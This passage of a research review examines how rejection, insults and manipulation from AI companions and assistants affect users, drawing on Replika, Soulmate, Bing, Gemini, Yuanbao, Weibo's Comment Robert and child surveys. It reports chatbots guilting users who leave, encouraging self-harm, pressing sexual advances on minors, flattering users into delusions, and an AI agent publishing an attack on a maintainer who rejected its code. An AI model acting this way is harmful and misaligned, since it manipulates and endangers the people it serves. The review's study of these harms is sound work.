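Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many users were therefore angry as customers, although someone who wants a refund can also want their companion back. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion as the user had known it.

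These figures count forum posts rather than users, and contented users have little reason to post, so the figures can't show what share of Replika's users were hurt. They also don't separate rejection from loss, because a companion that refuses intimacy may seem either to reject the user or to have been replaced by someone else.

De Freitas and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call identity discontinuity. To test it, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had stayed the same. Others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, was cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, but otherwise thought and acted as before. Half of each group also read that the company would let them restore the old version. They rated how much they would mourn on a scale from 0 to 100 (averages shown):

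| Imagined update | Companion unchanged | Companion cold | Effect of coldness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version gone | 8.5 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Old version available | 16.2 | 39.0 | 22.8 |

The option to restore the old companion roughly halved the effect of coldness on mourning, which suggests that much of the distress came from losing the companion permanently. But the option may also have made the coldness seem less like rejection, because a setting the company can reverse doesn't look like the companion's own decision. Users who could restore the old companion still expected to mourn more than those whose companion hadn't changed, so a temporary rejection may hurt too.

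This is the best evidence on withdrawn affection by itself, since the imagined app kept working and didn't insult anyone. But people may not react to a real situation as they do to an imagined one, and the study had no comparison group that imagined a human friend turning cold. The researchers asked about mourning, which is a better measure of loss than of rejection, so someone who felt humiliated but didn't miss the companion would have scored low.

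### Soulmate closes

Later in 2023, a companion app called Soulmate shut down. Some of its users had moved there from Replika after the February change. Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, noticed people discussing the closure and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Banks could then question users during the shutdown rather than months later, when they might misremember their feelings.

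The study collected written answers from 58 users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings: most users found the loss both emotional and technical, and often described it as a real or metaphorical death. Many tried to rebuild their companion on another app. According to Syracuse iSchool, Banks's department, a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

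Futurism describes two users who responded differently to the app's closure. One asked a companion named Allur whether to recreate him elsewhere. Allur said not to, and the user held a farewell ritual the day before the app closed. The other had his chatbot answer a set of questions, then used the answers to build an imitation of it on another app.

Replika users still had a companion, but it no longer responded as it used to, whereas Soulmate users lost theirs altogether. The Soulmate users had about a week's notice and could say goodbye, and in these accounts their companions did not turn against them. Their grief shows that loss can cause grief without hostility, so the grief among Replika users can't all count as evidence of rejection. Nobody measured the two groups with the same questionnaire, so it isn't clear which event hurt more.

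OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a closer comparison. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Reddit users reacted badly to both this change and Replika's, but posts about Replika contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more mentions of losing the companion completely. Replika's refusals may have added to the loss, but its users may also have been more attached to begin with, since many people use ChatGPT for work. With both apps, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

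### Who rejected whom?

Who users believe is responsible matters here too, but they are usually choosing between the companion and its maker rather than between a human and a machine. Laestadius and colleagues describe a user who didn't know about a software update and concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. The user was distressed, then thankful to learn from the forum that other people's companions had changed too. Blaming the update apparently made the same messages less hurtful, although this is a single anonymous account.

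Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts on endings from five Reddit groups and found that many users separate their companion from the company that runs it. One user described watching "as they tear my companion apart piece by piece", where "they" is the company. People who see the change this way have no reason to feel rejected, because they think the companion still loves them but can't show it. They may be just as upset, but over having a partner taken away.

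Others thought the companion had chosen to leave. One user wrote, "I'm heartbroken after this conversation. I guess it's over". Some described a forced breakup, in which the companion ended the relationship but the company was to blame. Strongly emotional posts appeared in all these groups, mostly from people who gave their companion a human name and described it as a partner or family member.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe what can prolong the distress. Users who thought they could repair the companion often kept trying, sometimes by loading old conversations into a new app. One user called this an addiction and a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back and accept it. People can't usually recreate a human partner who leaves, so losing a companion might hurt less at first but take longer to get over. Single posts can't establish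 this, because they don't show how the same person felt six months later.

### Nineteen changes to companion apps

The broadest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who listed 30 occasions on which companies closed or changed companion apps between February 2023 and May 2026. They analysed 19 of these using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, comparing the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before. To allow for other events that might have affected people's mood, they used three unrelated groups, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant.

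After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. Such posts were uncommon, so these increases were small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for the 12% increase runs from about −1% to 25%, so that increase may not be real. The increase in stress seemed to fade, and at the estimated rate stress would return to its previous trend after about 15 days.

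The kind of change mattered. If milder changes left the odds of suicidal expression unchanged, changes that removed or restricted an important part of the relationship would raise those odds by an estimated 46%, and loneliness by 35%. Do and colleagues counted both shutdowns and restrictions on romantic conversation as changes of this kind, so the result doesn't separate the effect of losing a companion from that of being refused by one. The posts also contained more positive grief-related language after such changes, which is hard to explain by distress alone.

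The results may overstate the harm. The researchers included only changes that had provoked complaints or cut off users' access completely. A change may also bring distressed users to a forum without making anyone more distressed. And the software identified suicidal thoughts from words and short phrases, so it may have wrongly flagged some posts about a companion's "death". On the other hand, the figures leave out people who were too upset to post or who left Reddit.

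Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they received a warning before an immersive AI conversation ended, especially if they were more attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication by the company made no clear difference to people's first reaction, but depression rose more over the following days when communication was poor.

### Insults, threats and indifference

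*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, which 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Human coders and a language model classified 29% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. The paper's examples include a companion saying "You're a failure".

They sorted the harm into six categories: harassment and violence (34%), violations of the rules of a relationship (26%), false information (19%), verbal abuse and hate (9%), encouragement of drug use or self-harm (7%), and violations of privacy (4%). Several smaller groups within these come close to hostility:

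| Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Verbal abuse, including insults, scolding and humiliation, made up 6.4% of the harmful excerpts but 1.9% of all excerpts. Even the 1.9% figure can't be read as the chance that a companion will insult its user, because people post screenshots of funny, touching or shocking conversations and leave out the ordinary ones. Some of the abuse was also aimed at other people, and users sometimes deliberately provoked extreme behaviour, for example by giving the chatbot imaginary weapons to see what it would do.

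The total may also be too high. Human coders found harm in 23% of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, compared with 29% in the full set, most of which only the language model had coded.

Disregard appeared about twice as often as verbal abuse. When one user said that their daughter was being bullied, Replika replied with a remark about it being Monday, which made the user very angry. Changing the subject would be merely rude from a stranger, but a companion that has spent months asking how the user feels leads them to expect sympathy, so its indifference can seem like a withdrawal of affection. The infidelity cases depend even more on the relationship. One user felt hurt and betrayed when their Replika described having sex with others, a reaction that would make no sense with a chatbot they had just met.

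Laestadius and colleagues also found that Replika sent users hurtful replies. It called one user in a crisis "boring", and told another that it no longer loved them and was talking to other people. In some cases it encouraged suicide or self-harm. Some users laughed at such replies, as some of Ludlage's participants did at their rude chatbot, but others said they felt worse. One of them, who got a thoughtless reply when about to self-harm, had nobody else to talk to and "needed" Replika to help.

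Of the 582 posts, 218 described negative experiences and 144 positive ones. The researchers had searched for posts with words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", so these counts don't show that Replika harmed more people than it helped. They also studied posts rather than interviewing people, so they couldn't ask how long the hurt lasted or whether the same words from a friend would have been worse.

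### Guilt at the goodbye

Companion apps can also be hostile when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did. Some replies blamed the user for leaving or implied that the companion would suffer. Others described holding the user back by force.

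The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five manipulative replies copied from real apps. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, with a plainer neutral reply, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app, from 0 to 100:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Angry or uneasy answers | Wish to stop using the app |
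| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | Not coded | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |

The percentages come from about 50 conversations per reply and include only people who wrote back. Someone who was upset and closed the window at once isn't counted, so the true share of upset people could be higher or lower.

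People mostly objected to neediness and control. When the app pretended to grab one person, they replied, "Are you threatening me?" Others stayed polite, though they had used the program for only 15 minutes. More than half of those who answered the plea "I need you!" replied courteously, which fits the idea that people follow social rules with machines out of habit. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Curiosity explained why the promise of "one more thing" worked so well.

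Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, but some of the Replika users studied by Laestadius and colleagues felt guilty about taking a break or deleting the app. The most likely reason for the difference is that 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for a companion, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected. A plea that a new user finds creepy may therefore hurt a long-term user. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers varied the length of the chat only between 5 and 15 minutes, and only for the "one more thing" reply.

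A chatbot's rudeness hurts less than a person's, perhaps partly because people can leave. Attachment makes leaving harder. People who read a controlling message from an unfamiliar app wanted to quit, whereas some attached Replika users stayed even though they called their companion "toxic" or compared it to an abusive partner.

After the live experiment, some participants discussed Jessie on Reddit. Jessie reminded one of former "friends" and another of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. A companion's words may hurt some people because they resemble what a human once said to them, which makes it hard to separate the hurt caused by the machine from the hurt caused by past human hostility.

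### Children and teenagers

Some of the Replika users who reported unwanted sexual advances on the forum were minors, according to Zhang and colleagues. The chatbot sometimes continued after users told it to stop. This is probably the clearest case of abuse by a companion app, since the harm doesn't depend on whether the user loved the chatbot. But the study didn't measure how distressed the young users were, and it couldn't verify anyone's age.

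The best-known case involves Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. In 2024, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the lawsuit alleges that the app's design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked safeguards. Because these allegations don't concern insults or rejection by the chatbot, the case isn't evidence about how much hostility from a companion hurts.

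In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Several users called the ban "absolute hell". A safety measure can cause distress even when the companion hasn't said anything cruel. The same problem arose with Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, which stopped working normally when its maker ran out of money. Do and colleagues cite research describing the emotional burden on families.

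Do and colleagues did not find stronger reactions when a change affected children or people with health problems. This is weak evidence that these groups don't react more strongly, because the study included few such events and measured posts on Reddit, where young children are unlikely to write.

### What happens over a year

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), one of the few long-term studies of users, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The study concerns companionship in general, so it doesn't show whether a hurtful episode has lasting effects. Almost two thirds of the original group didn't take part again, and they may include users whose companion had upset them.

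The finding still suggests how rejection by an AI companion could do lasting harm. A user who has seen less of their friends during the year has fewer people to turn to when the companion changes. But someone who loses a human partner may be in the same position, so losing an AI companion isn't necessarily worse.

A 2026 review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, notes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder, though distress can be severe without being one. But the strongest accounts of distress come from people in crisis, and few researchers have followed up with them.

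No study described here measures losing an AI companion and losing a human relationship on the same scale. The nearest comparison is with pets. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things ceased to exist. The users expected to mourn their pet most (74.8 out of 100), then Replika (64.0), and a favourite brand much less (46.6). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika (75.4 and 74.9), so they were distinguishing mourning from disappointment. But they were predicting their feelings, and the researchers didn't ask about losing a friend.

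Researchers could compare the two kinds of loss directly by studying people who have recently lost both an AI companion and a close friend or partner. Participants could fill in the same questionnaire about each loss, soon afterwards and again a year later. The researchers would also have to ask how close each relationship was, and whether it ended in rejection or in a loss that neither side chose.

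Assigning people to such losses would be harder to justify. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that volunteers who receive a companion for a study may grieve when the study takes it away. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying changes that companies make anyway. Sixth Tone reports that when new Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the chatbot Qwen shut its companion features immediately, while its rival Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. Comparing the two groups of users could show how much a sudden ending adds to the distress, but not how much a rejection adds, because neither change required the characters to reject anyone.

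## Hostile output from assistants and social bots in everyday use

Far more people use general-purpose assistants than companion apps. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while 8% had used a companion. Their most common reason was to get help with schoolwork, organisation or problem solving. Someone who asks an assistant for homework help has no relationship with it to lose, but also doesn't expect it to insult them.

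Nobody can predict when an assistant will insult its user, so the evidence comes from news reports, shared screenshots and surveys rather than experiments. It includes no matched group of people insulted by humans, so it can't show whether hostility from an AI hurts as much as hostility from a human. It does show how people react to hostility that no experimenter arranged.

### Bing, Gemini and Yuanbao

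In February 2023, Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, asked a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing, about its past mistakes. According to the agency's report, published by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot denied the mistakes and grew more hostile when asked to explain itself. It compared O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, said he had an ugly face and bad teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

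O'Brien knew that the chatbot couldn't think or feel. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), O'Brien explains that people can "intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still be deeply unsettled. But some of this reaction may have been shock at a search engine behaving so strangely. The same chatbot didn't insult Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, but he couldn't sleep after it told him that it loved him and that he didn't love his spouse.

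Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed the chatbot's hostile replies to long chats of 15 or more questions and to the model's tendency to answer in the tone of the question. But the Associated Press got defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Microsoft then limited how many questions in a row testers could ask on one topic.

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Without any argument beforehand, it produced a message for "you, human" that called him a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and asked him to die. Reddy says in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* that it scared him "for more than a day". His sister, who was sitting next to him, panicked.

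In a second interview, CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, Reddy described a racing heart, trouble sleeping over the following days and what he called "a sort of post-traumatic stress", though this was not a diagnosis. Some forum users suspected that someone had manipulated Gemini into writing the message, but Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it. Google called the reply "non-sensical" and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

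If his account is accurate, hostility from a machine can upset someone for days, whereas most experiments cover only a few minutes. The message was also far crueller than anything researchers could send to volunteers. The same message from a stranger might have kept him awake for weeks, so his account doesn't show that a machine's cruelty upsets people for as long as a person's does.

Reactions to Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, were milder. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that Yuanbao told a user who wanted help with code to "get lost" and called one request "dumb". Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had written the replies, but Tencent said it found no sign of this in its logs. A user who suspected a human might be as hurt as if a person had insulted them. Participants in laboratory experiments often have the opposite suspicion,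 that a supposed human is a program.

A month later, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year picture. After he tried several times to change it, Yuanbao produced a version with an obscenity about "your mom" in place of the greeting, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). It left him frustrated, as an ordinary malfunction might. Frustrated users rarely make international news, so the published cases probably overrepresent people who were badly shaken.

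### Continuing other people's quarrels

AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", according to Lancaster University's press release *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*. It describes an experiment from *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026), which used transcripts of five filmed arguments over parking spaces. At each step, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 the argument so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another.

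They scored every turn for impoliteness, giving two points for a stock insult or threat, one for each impolite word, and one for addressing the target as "you". They then adjusted the score for length. Before that adjustment, "idiot" scores 3 and "you idiot" scores 4.

ChatGPT's turns scored about 0.5 points lower than those of the real speakers (95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.73). But its scores rose by about 0.08 points per turn, or roughly one point over a dozen turns. (The printed interval, 0.1 to 0.14, doesn't contain this estimate, so 0.1 is probably a misprint for 0.01.) In one dispute, ChatGPT's lines came to include "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch a car with a key. One bystander had in reality said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move, but ChatGPT's version of her turn began "Jesus, get a grip".

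The score leaves out sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the humans'. ChatGPT's lines may therefore have been nastier than their scores. Tantucci and Culpeper mention an earlier small study in which people tended to judge unconventional insults as more impolite than stock ones. But the turns that followed implied insults tended to be less impolite, in both the human and the ChatGPT versions.

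ChatGPT was writing lines for people in a quarrel it was not part of. A scriptwriter with the same instructions would also have escalated the argument, because real arguments escalate. The driver whose car ChatGPT threatened never saw the threat, and the study did not measure anyone's distress. The experiment therefore shows that the model could write convincing abuse when asked what an angry person would say, but not that it would abuse a user who was rude to it. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT 4.0 responded to impolite prompts with less engagement rather than clear rudeness.

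*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* reports that OpenAI told Desmarais the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The result may still matter for role-play in which the user is one of the characters. Someone who asks a chatbot to play an angry ex-partner and then argues with it could receive the kind of line ChatGPT wrote for the drivers. The result also fits Microsoft's explanation that Bing's chatbot picked up the tone of the conversation.

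### Replies that nobody asked for

Comment Robert is a chatbot that replies publicly to randomly chosen posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. An account called the "Robert Victims Alliance" publishes screenshots that people send in, and its community has more than 390,000 members. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* analyses about 4,100 of these submissions from 2024, of which 3,946 were usable. A typical submission contains the user's post, Robert's reply and the user's comment on that reply.

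The researchers used software to rate how positive or negative each of these texts was. They also ran Robert's replies through Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic or insulting. Most replies were gentle and playful. Many users responded fondly, with nicknames such as "little radish head", but others were angry or disappointed, often because a reply seemed sarcastic or insincere. Some people who had posted something sad sounded more cheerful after Robert's reply, while some who had posted something happy ended up angry.

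Perspective gave the replies low scores for toxicity and insult, but it missed some of the worst ones. When the researchers read replies that had upset people, they found cruel jokes. One user complained that somebody had taken their razor blades away, and Robert's cheerful reply suggested another way to self-harm. Other users felt mocked when Robert kept praising their ordinary posts extravagantly. A company that relies on such software will therefore undercount hostile replies.

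Like the Replika screenshots, this sample favours funny and outrageous replies, so it can't show how often Robert hurts people. It leaves out people who were too embarrassed to show a reply to a large audience and people who simply ignored it. The word "victims" also seems to be partly a joke. The reactions in the sample are hard to interpret too, since people may make fun of a reply that hurt them.

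Robert's replies could hurt more than an ordinary assistant's. People who open ChatGPT have chosen to talk to a machine and can close the window, whereas someone who posts about a bad day is hoping to hear from friends and may be especially vulnerable when the bot replies instead. Other people can also read the reply, and part of the pain of public mockery is embarrassment in front of a human audience. That part may be much the same whether a bot or a person wrote the words, which would push the relative effect towards 1. But everyone on Weibo can see that Robert is a bot and often makes odd remarks, so onlookers may take the user's side more readily than they would against a human critic.

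Hostile words that don't hurt much can also cause harm when other people read them. In 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, submitted code to a free software project. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps run the project, rejected the code because only humans may contribute. The agent then published a thousand-word attack that named him and called him a prejudiced hypocrite.

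Shambaugh laughed when he read the hit piece an AI agent had written about him, according to WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?*, but within a day it was on the first page of Google results for his name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He worried that a future employer's software might find the post and advise against hiring him. A questionnaire about his mood would have recorded little harm. The agent's owner later said they had set it up to be assertive and hold strong opinions, so a human was partly responsible for its tone.

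### Are chatbots bullying children?

In October 2025, Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, announced a plan against school bullying. "AI chatbots are now bullying kids. It's not kids bullying kids," he told reporters, adding that chatbots were calling children losers and telling them to kill themselves. According to SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns*, Clare based the claim on "stories overseas" and a briefing he had received the day before from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

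*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI that is sceptical of the regulation, notes that the government's own review of bullying, published the same day, did not mention chatbots.

*AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025) reports the closest Australian case, a youth counsellor's account of a lonely 13-year-old boy who talked to dozens of AI companions. Some called him "ugly" and "disgusting" and said he had no chance of making friends. When he was suicidal and turned to one for help, it told him to kill himself. The broadcaster could not verify the account because of client confidentiality.

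A survey by Herbert and colleagues provided better evidence in 2026. Of the 1,539 children surveyed who had used an assistant or companion, 6% (about 90) said that one had bullied them or treated them hatefully. The most common form was saying mean things or calling them names (4%). Nine percent had seen an AI say mean or unfair things about a group of people, such as women or people with a disability.

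Clare was right that some children experience this, but the claim that chatbots have replaced other children as the bullies doesn't fit the review's figures, as SBS reports them. One in four students in years 4 to 9 reported being bullied every few weeks or more, while the 6% had experienced hostility from an AI at least once. Clare also said that, according to the briefing, most bullying was happening through TikTok and Snapchat, where the bullies are usually people.

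The survey may have undercounted or overcounted hostile output. Children took part through their parents, who had joined a paid or volunteer research panel, and some children may have hidden what they do with chatbots. Others may have counted insults they had asked for, in a roast or a game. In the same survey, 14% of users said an AI had at some time made them feel sad, upset or hurt, but they weren't asked whether hostility was the cause. A chatbot can upset a child without being hostile, for example by giving a blunt answer to a question about an illness.

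### Rare insults and many users

Companies describe hostile replies as very rare. Microsoft spoke of "a handful of examples" among a million testers, and Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a "low-probability anomaly". Microsoft's figure covers only the cases it knew about, and Tencent's phrase gives no rate. Even if both descriptions are accurate, many people could still receive insults.

The total hurt depends on how many people use a chatbot, how likely each is to receive an insult, and how much an insult hurts. Doubao, the most popular AI app in mainland China, had 155 million weekly users in December 2025, according to The Star. Suppose one user in 100,000 receives an insult each week, an invented rate that matches ten cases among a million testers. That would be 1,550 insults a week, or about 80,000 a year. If each hurts 0.64 times as much as a human's insult, the ratio in Ludlage's experiment,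 the weekly total would equal the hurt from about 990 human insults.

This total depends much more on the rate than on the relative effect. Raising the relative effect from 0.64 to 1 increases the total by just over half, but the rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If 4% of Doubao's users had ever had an experience like that of the Australian children whom an AI called names, more than six million people would be affected. A company that wants to reduce distress therefore gains more from knowing how often its chatbot insults people than whether each insult hurts 60% or 90% as much as a human's.

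A total or average of users' hurt can also hide the most serious cases. One suicide attempt is worse than a minute's annoyance for a thousand people, even if the thousand people's mood ratings add up to more. Reddy, who had his sister beside him, thought the Gemini message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm to act. With millions of users, even a very rare message will sometimes reach such a person.

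One advantage of scale is that a company can change a chatbot for all its users at once, which nobody can do with the children in a school.

### When agreement does more harm

Several of the lawsuits that people cite as evidence of chatbot cruelty describe chatbots that were affectionate or agreed with the user. One case concerns a 14-year-old who died after months on Character.AI, where the chatbot called him "sweet king" and begged him to "come home" (Chapman, 2025, *Death of 'sweet king'*). The family of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT echoed and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Ruston and Tabb, 2025, *Learning from the Tragic Teen Death Linked to ChatGPT*).

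The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes two later cases. A father alleges that Gemini deepened his 36-year-old son's delusions and encouraged his suicide, while calling itself his "wife" and him "my king". Google said that Gemini had referred the man to crisis services. In Canada, the family of a girl wounded in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting alleges that OpenAI knew the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack and failed to stop them. Nobody claims in this case that the chatbot was rude to the shooter.

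These are allegations, and a court may find that the chatbots did not cause the deaths or injuries. Even if they are all true, a chatbot that lovingly encourages a person to die isn't being hostile, so counting such cases as hostility would make machine insults seem more deadly than the evidence shows.

A friendly chatbot may be more dangerous than a rude one because the user gets no warning to stop. People who read a companion chatbot's threatening or needy reply to a goodbye wanted to quit the app. Insults also lead people to tell someone. In Herbert and colleagues' survey, 63% of the children whom an AI had made to feel bad had talked to a real person about it at least some of the time. A child who feels understood doesn't have that reason to tell anyone. More children reported controlling behaviour by an AI (13%) than bullying (6%), and some of the controlling behaviour was flattering,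 such as suggesting that only the AI really understood them (5%).

McLennan also interviewed Jodie, a 26-year-old woman who used ChatGPT in the early stages of psychosis. She didn't think it had caused her illness, but it agreed with her false beliefs, including that her friends wanted her to fail. She was hospitalized, and repairing her relationships took a long time. Reddy knew at once that something was wrong with Gemini's message and told the press, whereas Jodie found her conversations hard to read only afterwards, when she could see how they had affected her.

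The two kinds of harm can overlap. The chatbot that told the 13-year-old to kill himself was cruel, but by the counsellor's account it also agreed with what he was already thinking. The greater danger in such a case is that the child might do what the chatbot says, and asking how much the words hurt his feelings would miss that.
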